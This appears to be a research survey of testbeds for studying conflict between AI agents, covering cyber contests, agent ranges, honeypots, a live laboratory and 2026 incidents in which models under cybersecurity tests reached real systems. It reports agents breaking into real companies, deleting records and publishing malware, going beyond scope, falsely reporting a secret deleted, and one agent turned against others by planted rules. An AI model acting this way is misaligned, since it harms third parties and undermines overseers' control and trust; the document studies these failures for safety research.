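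Each system defended a host that ran the same set of small programs, which none of the teams had seen before. A system could replace a program with a repaired version, filter its network traffic, or prove that a rival's copy had a flaw by crashing it in a controlled way or reading protected data from it. DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, a brochure for spectators, explains that the referee mixed these attacks with thousands of legitimate requests. A defender therefore had to keep answering requests while under attack.

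Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who helped design the contest, give the scoring formula. For each program in each round,

score = A × S × E

Availability, A, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the program still works properly and quickly. Security, S, is 2 if no rival has broken into the program and 1 if any has. Evaluation, E, is 1 plus the share of rivals whose copies the system has broken into. A system that keeps its program fully available, keeps rivals out and breaks into three of its six rivals scores A × S × E = 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. If its program stops working, it scores 0 whatever else it does, which Price and colleagues wanted because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure.

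Repairs also carried a penalty, since replacing a program set its availability to 0 for one round. Over n rounds, a system that attacks nobody but is successfully attacked every round scores n if it leaves the flaw alone and 2(n − 1) if it repairs the flaw perfectly in the first round. The repair therefore raises the score only if at least three rounds remain. If nobody was going to attack, the repair loses two points. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so systems that repaired programs in advance often lost points for no benefit. Computerworld reported that one system, Rubeus, apparently removed a repair and accepted the flaw because the repair was hurting its availability score.

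Because the rules did not penalise attacks, systems used tactics the organisers had not planned for. Some launched attacks that were almost certain to fail, which gave their rivals more traffic to analyse and could hide real attacks. One team's attacks went into an endless loop after scoring, using up the processor time of the host they had broken into. The organisers had limited the number of attacks to stop systems from flooding one another, but a single looping attack had a similar effect. Price and colleagues did not measure how much it hurt the victims. The looping was destructive behaviour that went beyond breaking in, but the people who programmed the system had chosen it.

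Several teams also hid back doors in their repaired programs so that they could break into any copies rivals made, but no rival used one. Another team planted a decoy flaw that other systems could find in analysis but could not reach on the contest's hardware, and several of those systems wasted attacks on it.

### A physical air gap

DARPA contained the contest by physically separating its computers from every outside network. DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016) required staff to remove all wireless devices from the enclosure and disconnect every communications cable that crossed its boundary. After that, no digital media could enter. Only referees and approved officials could enter, and only after a security sweep. According to Computerworld, only power cables and cooling water crossed the boundary, and a robot lifted out discs so that officials could follow the contest on separate computers.

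DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016) describes a messier contest. The backup robot failed that morning. Referees sent out data on a USB drive, which a cadet caught. About a day after play ended, a referee found that someone had run power cables through the wall of the enclosure to audio-visual equipment. The log contains no sign that data leaked, but even a physical gap needs inspection for as long as the isolation is needed.

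DARPA (2014) added a second barrier by making the contest's operating system incompatible with all other software, so programs written for it could not run elsewhere. This made the contest somewhat less realistic. The system had no threads or shared memory and only seven system calls (requests a program makes to its operating system), according to Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016). Modern language-model agents rely on ordinary tools and documentation, so they could do little in such an environment without extensive adaptation.

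Two other precautions would transfer more easily. According to DARPA's *Finalist Event Information*, the systems might face several contests after staff disconnected them, without being told which was the final. Researchers could similarly hide from agents which of several runs will count. The plan also let referees pause the contest if anyone attacked the contest itself.

The referees used pauses to work out whether a fault lay in the contest's infrastructure or in a competing system. When Mayhem, the leading system, began submitting attacks on programs that had already left the contest, its team asked for a reboot. The referees paused play twice, tested their own software and found nothing wrong. DARPA's programme manager said he would allow the reboot only if every team agreed, and they did not. Mayhem still won the $2 million first prize (DARPA, 2016). Researchers who run language-model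 agents need a similar procedure, because a broken connection can easily look like an agent that has given up.

### Training in simulation and testing in emulation

Agents that learn by trial and error need far more practice than the 96 rounds of the Cyber Grand Challenge. CybORG, a training environment for attacking and defending agents, offers both a simulated network and an emulated one. The simulator can run many games quickly because it only updates a description of the network. Researchers can then test an agent's learned policy, its rule for choosing actions, on the emulated network, which runs real software.

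Some of what a policy learns in a simulator may not work on an emulated network. Restoring a machine might take one turn and always succeed in the simulator, but on an emulated network the machine might take minutes to restart, and a service might fail to come back. The agent also has to work out from messy logs what it could observe directly in the simulator. Agents that took turns in the simulator never learned what happens when two of them change the same machine at once, which matters a great deal for studying conflict. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that the simplified actions of such agents do not transfer to working networks. Language-model agents avoid part of the problem because they write real commands from the start, but each run then takes hours instead of moments.

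In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a rough measure of how much a rule-based description can miss. They assembled ranges automatically from building blocks, each containing real software with a publicly known flaw. They had agents attack each block alone and recorded what access an attacker needed and what it gained. The system then joined three blocks into a path only if each step gave the attacker what the next one required. For example, a step that only let the attacker read files could not lead to one that required running commands.

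In a sample of 200 ranges that satisfied all the rules, 190 networks started correctly, but the testing agent completed the whole attack in only 120. In the other 70 running networks, the attack path was never shown to work. Some of these failures may be due to the testing agent, since a second model retried 150 of the project's rejected ranges and completed 12. Even so, a simulator that relied on the same rules would have treated all 70 paths as open.

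### Building ranges in bulk

The full project started with 239 building blocks and 20 network layouts (five templates at four sizes each). The system's rules narrowed 23,789 combinations to 1,840 candidate ranges. Jiang and colleagues kept the 1,148 in which an agent completed the attack and a separate program confirmed it. These cover 287 attack paths, each in networks of four sizes. Deploying a candidate and running its initial test took 16.2 minutes on average, and nobody had to design each range by hand.

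Four models then attacked the finished ranges without the instructions the testing agent had used. They completed 23.5% to 55.7% of the attacks when told which services to target and what known flaws those services had, but only 4.5% to 15.4% when told just the entry address and the objective. Many runs broke into the first machine but got no further than the second. Each model attacked each range only once under each condition, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

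Jiang and colleagues could test the effect of network size separately because each path appears at four sizes. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, the success rate fell by roughly ten percentage points, while the time agents spent rose by 71% to 84%. The extra machines mainly gave the agents more to search. A small network may therefore be adequate for studying a conflict over one server if the agents have enough time.

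None of these ranges contains an opponent, so the attacker can leave for an hour and return to an unchanged network. That would be unlikely if another agent were working on the network.

### Ranges with a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added opponents in their "dynamic" ranges, where one agent attacks while one or more others repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond. They tried three arrangements on two networks, using Claude Opus 4.6 for both attack and defense, and gave each attacker an hour to capture hidden flags.

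| Defence | Flags taken, 6 hosts | Flags taken, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the host |
| One agent on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent that controls every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A single agent that controlled every host defended the larger network as well as 30 separate agents did, and cost $1.31 instead of $63. However, both arrangements stopped the attacker by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. Under the rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge, every program would have scored 0 for availability and therefore 0 overall. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the flags but not the services still running, so their perfect defence result includes this outage.

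The researchers also ran longer contests on two networks from Cyber Ranges, a company that employs some of them. On the network that imitates a technology company's, the attacker took over 11 hosts in about four hours when unopposed. Against a defender, it took over only six in about 12 hours, but it still gained control of the central directory. The defender had changed the passwords but left the monitoring system insecure, and the attacker found the new passwords there. Each agent thus had to deal with the results of the other's actions, which can't happen on a static range.

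The second network imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. With a defender present, the attacker made no progress in almost seven hours. Without one, it took over all the target hosts, but only after about 48 hours spread over several sessions, so the comparison overstates the defender's effect. The attacker also failed against a smaller defender model, even though that model had put its blocking rules on the wrong machine. Strong passwords and other existing protections were mainly what stopped the attacker.

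The paper's main claim is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. Those figures are for the best defence in each case, and weaker defences left the attacker with 60% to 85% of its targets. The defenders also knew the whole network in advance and, in the longer contests, had a 30-minute head start. The results show that defenders can make a large difference, but there were too few runs to tell how large it usually is.

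In an attack-and-defence contest, each side protects its own machines and attacks the other's. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a study of one such contest between language-model agents, by Francesco Balassone and colleagues, which found no statistically significant difference between attackers and defenders. A small experiment can miss a real difference, so the two may not have been equally good. The commercial platform that hosted the contest has since closed, so nobody can repeat it there. Researchers who want their results to stay repeatable need copies of the machines and the scoring software, like those DARPA released from its final.

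### Skill under orders and aggression without them

Ordering an agent to attack hides whether it would do so on its own, and the usual scoring makes reluctance hard to see. Jiang and colleagues count refusals and early stops as failed attacks, so an agent that declines to continue gets the same score as one that can't. When agents in the dynamic ranges paused to wait for instructions, the operator told them to continue. Prompting them makes sense in a test of skill, but in a test of inclination the pause might be the most important event in the run.

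The best evidence from these ranges of what agents are inclined to do was accidental. When attackers could not reach their intended targets, some attacked the platform that hosted the range, its management network and the defender's machine. In one run, the attacker read the defender's private instructions on a computer the two shared and used the passwords in them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues responded by putting the platform and the defender's machine explicitly out of scope and moving the two agents to separate computers. These incidents suggest that agents ordered to attack may extend a conflict to targets nobody named, but they don't show that agents would attack without such orders.

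To measure unprompted aggression, researchers would have to give the agents neutral tasks. One agent might have to move a company's mail to a new server while another installs updates on the same machines. Both would need administrator rights, so that either could lock the other out, but neither would be told to. The agents should have to compete for something specific, such as the only period when the server may be offline. The four checks that Xie and colleagues used on shared machines could confirm that the conflict is real.

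The scoring must also give agents a viable option not to attack each other. The table compares the rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge with a modified version in which a successful attack also halves the victim's availability. Both cases have two systems, A and B, with one program each.

| What happens | Original score, A and B | Modified score, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
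| Only A attacks | 4 and 1 | 4 and 0.5 |
| Both attack | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Under the original rules, each agent gains by attacking, whatever the other does, and fighting leaves neither worse off than peace would, so they have no reason to negotiate. Under the modified rules, each is still tempted to attack, but both do worse if they attack each other than if neither attacks, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A truce now has some value, and researchers can see whether agents look for one. Researchers could also remove the reward for breaking in, so that an attack harms the rival without raising the attacker's score. Agents would then have less reason to attack unless they cared about coming first.

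To negotiate, agents need a way to send messages and preferably a person they can ask for a decision. The rules must also allow negotiation. DARPA's organisers worked hard to discourage collusion between teams, which was sensible in a contest with prizes but would rule out the agreements that researchers studying truces need to observe. Agents should also be able to stop and report an unfinished task without a penalty, or the researchers will again confuse persistence with hostility.

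Tests of skill would still be a useful comparison. Suppose agents lock out a rival in 5% of runs with neutral tasks. If the same agents succeed in 80% of runs when ordered to do it, they evidently could have done it more often and mostly chose not to. If they succeed in only 5% of runs when ordered, their restraint may just be a lack of skill, and a more capable model could behave quite differently on the same network.

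## Honeypots and live laboratories

In a cyber range, researchers choose the agents and write their instructions. They have less of this control in honeypots and live laboratories. That can bring out behaviour nobody planned, but it is often hard to tell afterwards who or what caused it.

### Low- and high-interaction honeypots

A low-interaction honeypot imitates only what an attacker can see of a machine from the network. The most basic kind records traffic sent to unused internet addresses and never replies. Vrable, Ma and colleagues (2005) report in *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm* that such monitors have covered more than 16 million addresses at once and tracked major outbreaks of worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. But most attacks don't get far without a reply, so these monitors record little about them.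 Other low-interaction honeypots send simple replies and so record more of the attack, but they contain no real software to break into.

A high-interaction honeypot runs a real operating system and real applications. The attacker can break in, install programs and explore while researchers record everything. Running these honeypots at scale was expensive in 2005. The largest such system that Vrable and colleagues knew of needed 40 servers to cover 2,000 IP addresses.

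A low-interaction honeypot may be enough to count visiting agents, but to learn how an agent treats a competitor, researchers need a machine with processes, files and accounts that the agent could damage.

### How Potemkin created machines on demand

Vrable and colleagues built Potemkin to get the realism of high-interaction honeypots at a much larger scale. They observed that a honeypot is idle until somebody contacts it, so a conventional network of honeypots uses far less than one percent of its processing power and memory for its intended purpose.

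When a worm sends a message to a Potemkin address where no machine is running, the message arrives at a gateway, the only connection between Potemkin's servers and the internet. The gateway picks a server with spare capacity, and that server creates a virtual machine to answer at that address. The gateway lets through only one message of a given type per minute from each source. Otherwise, one outside computer scanning thousands of addresses to see which respond would cause Potemkin to create thousands of machines that each received one message.

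Starting a virtual machine from scratch could take so long that the attacker's connection would time out, so each server keeps a reference machine with the operating system and applications already running. The server copies this machine, gives the copy address A, and delivers the waiting messages. Vrable and colleagues call this "flash cloning".

The clone needs almost no memory of its own at first. All the clones on a server read the reference machine's memory, and a clone gets a private copy of a block only when it changes that block. If the reference machine uses 128 megabytes and each clone changes one megabyte, 100 clones and the reference machine need 228 megabytes in total, compared with 12,800 for 100 full copies. When a clone is no longer useful, the server deletes it and reuses the memory.

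In live tests, Potemkin emulated more than 64,000 honeypots on a handful of servers. At any given moment, most of them would have been only addresses, each becoming a machine if someone contacted it. The prototype ran only a modified version of Linux and could not yet support disks reliably, so it demonstrated scale better than variety.

### Turning traffic back inside

Vrable and colleagues describe scalability, fidelity and containment as competing aims. Cloning eased the conflict between scalability and fidelity, but an infected clone may try to attack outside systems, and every restriction on its traffic makes it less realistic. If the gateway blocks all outgoing traffic, the clone cannot complete the exchange that opens a connection, so most attacks never start. If the gateway allows only replies, the clone cannot look up website addresses, and malware cannot contact its controller for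 instructions.

Potemkin's gateway could allow replies to computers that had recently made contact, handle address lookups locally, and redirect other traffic back into the honeypot. When an infected clone tried to reach an outside computer, the gateway could create another clone to pose as that computer. The worm would then infect the new clone, and researchers could watch it spread without endangering the real computer. The gateway had to limit this cloning because a fast worm could otherwise use up every server.

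Turning traffic back is better for reproducing how an infection spreads than for reproducing an exchange with a particular server. If B is the malware controller's server, a clone posing as B has no instructions to give, so researchers can't see what the malware would have done next. The same problem would arise with an agent that expects to download a particular tool from B.

Vrable and colleagues also designed Potemkin to give each intrusion a separate "universe", a private set of addresses in which it could spread without meeting other intrusions. Otherwise, if two strangers each infected a clone with a different worm, a reply to one stranger could carry the other's worm, and the researchers would have helped it to spread. Researchers could still let chosen intrusions share a universe, since some malware depends on other malware. The Nimda worm, for example, used a back door that an earlier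 worm had left behind.

Researchers cannot observe conflict between intruders when each is kept in a separate universe. Vrable and colleagues mention that botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under one controller, routinely repaired the flaws in machines they took over to keep competitors out. Ordinary programs were therefore practicing lockout two decades before the experiments with language-model agents. To see one stranger's agent lock out another's, researchers would have to let the agents share a machine and accept the extra risk to outsiders.

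### Telling agents from scripts and people

Most visitors to a honeypot are simple scripts, so researchers who want to study agents first have to find the agents among them. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, placed decoy servers at ten addresses in various countries. They gave some of the decoys sensitive-sounding names and listed them in search engines that hackers use. The decoys ran an adapted version of Cowrie, a program that imitates a remote-login service. They fell between low and high interaction, because visitors could log in, run commands and read files, but Cowrie imitated the machine's responses.

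Reworr and Volkov planted text in the decoys asking visitors to do something unusual. A script would ignore the request because it does not understand language, but an agent might comply. A person might comply too, so the researchers also measured response times. In their own tests, agents running GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not have identified agents, because most scripts were just as fast.

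In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and Reworr and Volkov found eight potential agents. They counted a visitor as a potential agent if it responded to the planted text, however slowly. One of the two they describe in detail often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they thought it was more likely a person following the request, so at least one of the eight was probably a false positive.

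The method can also miss agents. An agent that recognises the planted text and ignores it looks like a script, and one that reasons at length before each command looks like a person. Because the count can include false positives and miss real agents, the true number could be higher or lower than the eight detected.

Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had recorded 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. It listed 14 potential agents and three that the project considers confirmed because they also responded quickly. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, with two of them accounting for four each, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

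Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI-run cyberattacks, give a later total of over 21 million attempts, still with 14 potential agents and three confirmed. At the earlier rate, the additional 4.4 million or so attempts would have produced about four more detections. The lack of new detections could be chance, particularly as several of the earlier ones came from the same address, or agents may have become better at ignoring planted text. It is therefore only weak evidence that fewer agents are attacking.

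### Newer honeypots

Newer projects have recorded many attacks, but their totals do not show how many of the attackers were agents. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes HIVE-AI, a honeypot that imitates five AI services and received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. *Proof Over Prediction*, by the security company Zenity, reports nearly 10,000 attempts against the company's own network of AI-themed decoys. Both figures count attacks on AI services, and a person or a simple script could have carried out those attacks.

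Zenity also found attackers using hijacked AI services to run agents against other organisations. This creates a containment problem that older decoys did not have. If a honeypot includes a working language model to be convincing, the model's answers may help an attacker break in elsewhere, even if the honeypot's own machines never contact the victim.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) try to identify the model and harness behind an attack without relying on planted instructions. Their decoys offer something valuable, such as login details, but ask for information first. One requires a written record of the proposed change. Models word and organise such records differently, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. Other requests reveal the harness. For instance, if the harness masks passwords before its model sees them, the agent may later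 try to log in with the masked version.

The system named the right model out of 15 in about 90% of tests, and the right harness out of four in 92%. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them. The researchers tested only their own agents, so the results don't measure how many agents are attacking real systems. The classifier also picks the closest match from its list of known models, so it could misidentify a model that isn't on the list.

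Identifying models could still help explain conflicts between agents run by strangers. The truces in Anthropic's migration experiment were all between copies of one model. If two agents met on a decoy, the same method might show whether they were also copies of the same model.

### Which agents a honeypot attracts

A honeypot records only the agents that come to it and stay. Reworr and Volkov point out that attackers who target well-protected or specialised systems may behave differently from those who try a public login service. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed signs to look for, and in 19% without the list. Cheap, familiar honeypots may therefore attract mostly careless agents.

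Decoys can still fool skilled attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study of 120 professional security testers on a network containing decoys. All 120 interacted extensively with the decoys, even when the researchers had warned them about the decoys. Before deploying a honeypot, researchers can test it on their own agents. In *Honeyval* (2026), agents including Claude Code and Gemini CLI can report that they have detected a honeypot and leave. Such a test also needs genuine applications, because an agent that suspects everything would detect every honeypot.

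Even a convincing honeypot will rarely show two agents fighting. Palisade Research's decoys detected roughly one potential agent a month, so two would almost never have been on the same decoy at once. Researchers mostly see an agent attacking a machine that nobody is using. They could run their own agent on the decoy and see whether visiting agents leave it alone, stop it or steal its work. This would give the visitors a target, but the researchers would be choosing one of the two agents in the encounter.

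Decoys inside an organisation may be more useful for this purpose. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing them where none of the organisation's own agents has reason to go, so that any contact shows that an agent has exceeded its scope. A decoy could look like another agent's working directory or a long-running job. An agent that deleted the files or stopped the job would reveal how it treats others' work without destroying anything of value. The organisation would also know which model the agent was and what instructions it had.

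Without a honeypot, observers often can't tell who runs an agent, and its posts alone don't show whether it acted on its own or followed someone's orders. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who searched for traces of unsupervised agents, such as odd names and repeated phrases. They found likely activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were only a few posts, and much of the activity was unconfirmed. The volunteers could not link most of the new sites to a company.

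### A live laboratory with six agents

In a live laboratory, researchers know which models they are running and can read the agents' logs. Shapira and colleagues set one up in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that gives a model lasting memory, tools and messaging accounts. Four agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat platform Discord. Two others, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and used a different server.

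Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agent could run any command on that machine and rewrite its own instructions. OpenClaw's security advice warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, but Shapira and colleagues deliberately ignored this. The twenty researchers spent their two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

The agents could also act unprompted, through check-ins every 30 minutes and scheduled jobs, but they rarely made much use of this. Most of their actions began with a message from a person, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work independently.

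### Harm to other agents and to their own servers

In the clearest case of one agent acting against another, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added a special day on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash then sent Flux manipulative emails to get it to shut down. Ash also removed people from the chat server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the document with Jarvis without being asked.

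Ash refused to follow the planted rules about half the time. When it did, the researcher reworded them, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, until it complied. The attack broke the separation between Ash's own instructions and text that an outsider could change. The case shows that an outsider can turn an agent against its neighbours, but unlike the agents in the migration experiment, Ash was instructed to attack.

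Agents also wasted one another's resources. A researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour before stopping on their own. Flux had also set up a job that would check indefinitely for messages from Ash. In another trial, Flux mistook its own posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code so that the two could compare code. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

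In another case, the agents Doug and Mira agreed to remember every conversation with a researcher who was not their owner. Each kept a file that grew with every exchange, without telling the owner. The researcher then sent a series of emails with attachments of about ten megabytes, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. Because a person sent the attachments, the failure is stronger evidence of missing storage limits than of how the agents behave.

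Ash did much of its damage to itself. It had promised to keep a researcher's secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. With the researcher's approval, it reset its email program instead. This cut off its access to email, so its owner had to reinstall the software. The message remained on the provider's server, although Ash reported that the secret was gone. On another occasion, a researcher who was angry that Ash had published his name rejected one remedy after another until Ash deleted parts of its memory, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people.

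The most complete loss followed a failed identity check. Ash recognised an impostor who had taken its owner's name in one chat channel, but not in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt. On his orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, and gave him administrative access.

### Cooperation and refusals

The agents sometimes helped one another. Doug had refused a researcher's request to move some files, while Mira had complied. When their owner reminded both to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug noticed the difference and warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira thanked Doug and said it would refuse in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this in its memory.

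Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers, including how to cope with a website that blocks automated visitors. When the method failed on Mira's machine, the two agents adapted it. The exchange was friendly, but the website's operators may not have welcomed it.

In other cases, the agents refused. One declined to broadcast a fake announcement designed to make other agents reveal their identifiers and spread false information. Jarvis refused to bypass the email software and alter stored emails directly, and Ash refused to forge a sender's address.

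Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right, but they confirmed it by asking the chat account that the email said was stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account. If the warning had been true, they would probably have trusted the impostor.

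### Which parts were real

Shapira and colleagues describe the laboratory as an isolated server environment, but the isolation covered only some of it.

| Part | Real or isolated | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Separate from the researchers' own computers, but connected to the internet | Agents could install software and use outside services |
| Chat servers | Private servers on a commercial platform | Owners could decide who joined |
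| Email | Real accounts with the provider Proton | Agents could write to people outside the laboratory |
| Moltbook, a social network for agents | Real and public | Outsiders and their agents could read what Ash posted |
| The "constitution" | A document on a public hosting service | A person could change an agent's rules from outside |
| Language models | The providers' live services | Quinn's replies on political topics broke off with an unexplained error |
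| Owner's personal records in one test | Invented | A leak exposed no real bank account |

The open connections let Ash publish the names of six researchers on Moltbook without their consent. Ash also posted there about resetting its email, and people outside the laboratory later reported that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The accusation was wrong, and the list has since disappeared. Nobody in the laboratory had arranged this encounter, and it would not have happened in a closed testbed.

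### Existence without rates

Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that serious failures could happen, not to measure how often. One example is enough to show that, and the open design revealed failures few people would have thought to test for, such as Flux mistaking itself for a twin. But the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate like those Xie and colleagues measured. Ash refused about half the time, but that isn't a rate either, because the researcher kept changing the wording until Ash gave in.

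People's influence is also hard to separate from the agents' influence on one another. Before the planned relay between Ash and Flux, their owner saw them replying to each other, thought they were stuck in an endless loop, and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. The owner misread the exchange as it happened, so an outsider who reads only the agents' messages could easily do the same.

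In the cases Shapira and colleagues describe, each attempt to harm another agent began with a person's request, while Doug warned Mira without being asked. These cases don't show that agents are peaceful when left alone, because these agents seldom acted on their own and nobody gave them conflicting tasks. The laboratory was also small, with six agents over 14 days, or at most 84 agent-days. If an unprovoked attack happened on average once in 1,000 agent-days, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.999^84, or about 8%.

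The cases also do not allow a fair comparison of the two models. Ash, which ran on Kimi, appears in most of the harmful cases, but it also received much of the provocation. Doug and Mira had a different owner and chat server, and researchers did not run the same series of attacks on them.

A second laboratory could separate these influences by alternating weeks of provocation with weeks of ordinary work, and by recording whether a person, a schedule or another agent had prompted each action. Researchers could also resample particular incidents. For example, they might return Ash to the moment it read the planted rules and run it 100 times with the rules and 100 times without them. Every run would need the same inbox, Moltbook posts and version of the shared document. Since nobody can reset the live services, the researchers would have to replace them with imitations.

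## Cases in which models under test reached real systems

Shapira and colleagues connected their agents to live services on purpose. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute each discovered that models in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations or people, in some cases through connections the testers did not know about. In two of these incidents, agents from separate runs found one another. The incidents were unplanned, so they have no control groups, and investigators had to reconstruct them from the agents' records. They are still the most direct evidence of how containment fails with capable agents.

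OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. Its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents. The company added a fourth on 9 September, and the four together involved seven runs. All seven runs used capture-the-flag tasks from one outside partner, Irregular. Every prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but the machines in the exercise had an open connection, apparently because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products. One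 agent worked alone in each run, for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In one task, the fictional target company had the same name as a real company's website. Opus 4.7 attempted this task in four runs. It had trouble reaching its assigned target, found the real company online and broke into it, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model's reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The four agents, which had no contact with one another, all wrongly assumed that a company with the right name, reachable from the exercise, must be part of it.

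In the Mythos 5 incident, according to a document inside the exercise, someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package, but no such package existed on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the target to install it. It needed more than 1,300 further actions to carry out the plan, mostly because it struggled to open an account. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

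PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its login details in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

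Early in this run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, although that date was correct. Anthropic is unsure what the intended solution was, but thinks publishing the package is plausible. If so, the task required an action that is safe only on an imitation of PyPI, but the agent had access to the real PyPI.

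In the third incident, the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while an internal research model was still working on it. The model searched for the machine elsewhere, used about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) considering whether the internet was real, and decided that it was a complete replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into neighbouring machines, which belonged to unrelated third parties. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

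The model mistook these machines for targets assigned to other contestants, and so concluded that they were in scope. Anthropic does not discuss what this implies for conflict between agents. The model was at least willing to break into systems it thought others were working on, although it may not have expected this to harm the other contestants.

The earliest incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The agent tried to abort its task but could not, and afterwards broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others, and its preliminary view is that it was no more severe than they were. A working way to abort the task might have helped. In later re-runs of the research model's case, a command for ending a broken task without penalty was enough to make that model give up soon after its target disappeared.

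None of these attacks was discovered when it happened. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and identified three incidents the next day. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the January incident among those runs in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

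Dividing seven runs by 141,006 does not give the chance that Claude attacks a real system when it can. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because access was possible, and does not report how many of the agents in them found a connection or how many had a reason to look for one.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, so it took real systems for simulated ones. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own when it realised its target was real.

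By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 mostly recognised the evidence from the incident as real when they saw it piece by piece, so the original agent was probably able to do so too. Re-runs suggested that the research model's decision to stop had been lucky.

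The revision concerns the models more than the testbed. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended. It also maintains that no model pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it had done. It is harder to establish what the models believed. Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not express, based on measurements of the models' internal activity, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

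Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own analysis, although the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check it. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a spokesperson for the partner, Irregular, said it was still conducting its own investigation. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

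### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found about the OpenAI incident during six days at the company. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

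OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software through Artifactory, an internal service that stores packages. There, agents could see traces of other agents' downloads. With ordinary permissions, they could also create directories that others could see, and they wrote messages in the directory names.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to Artifactory, where agents are already leaving messages |
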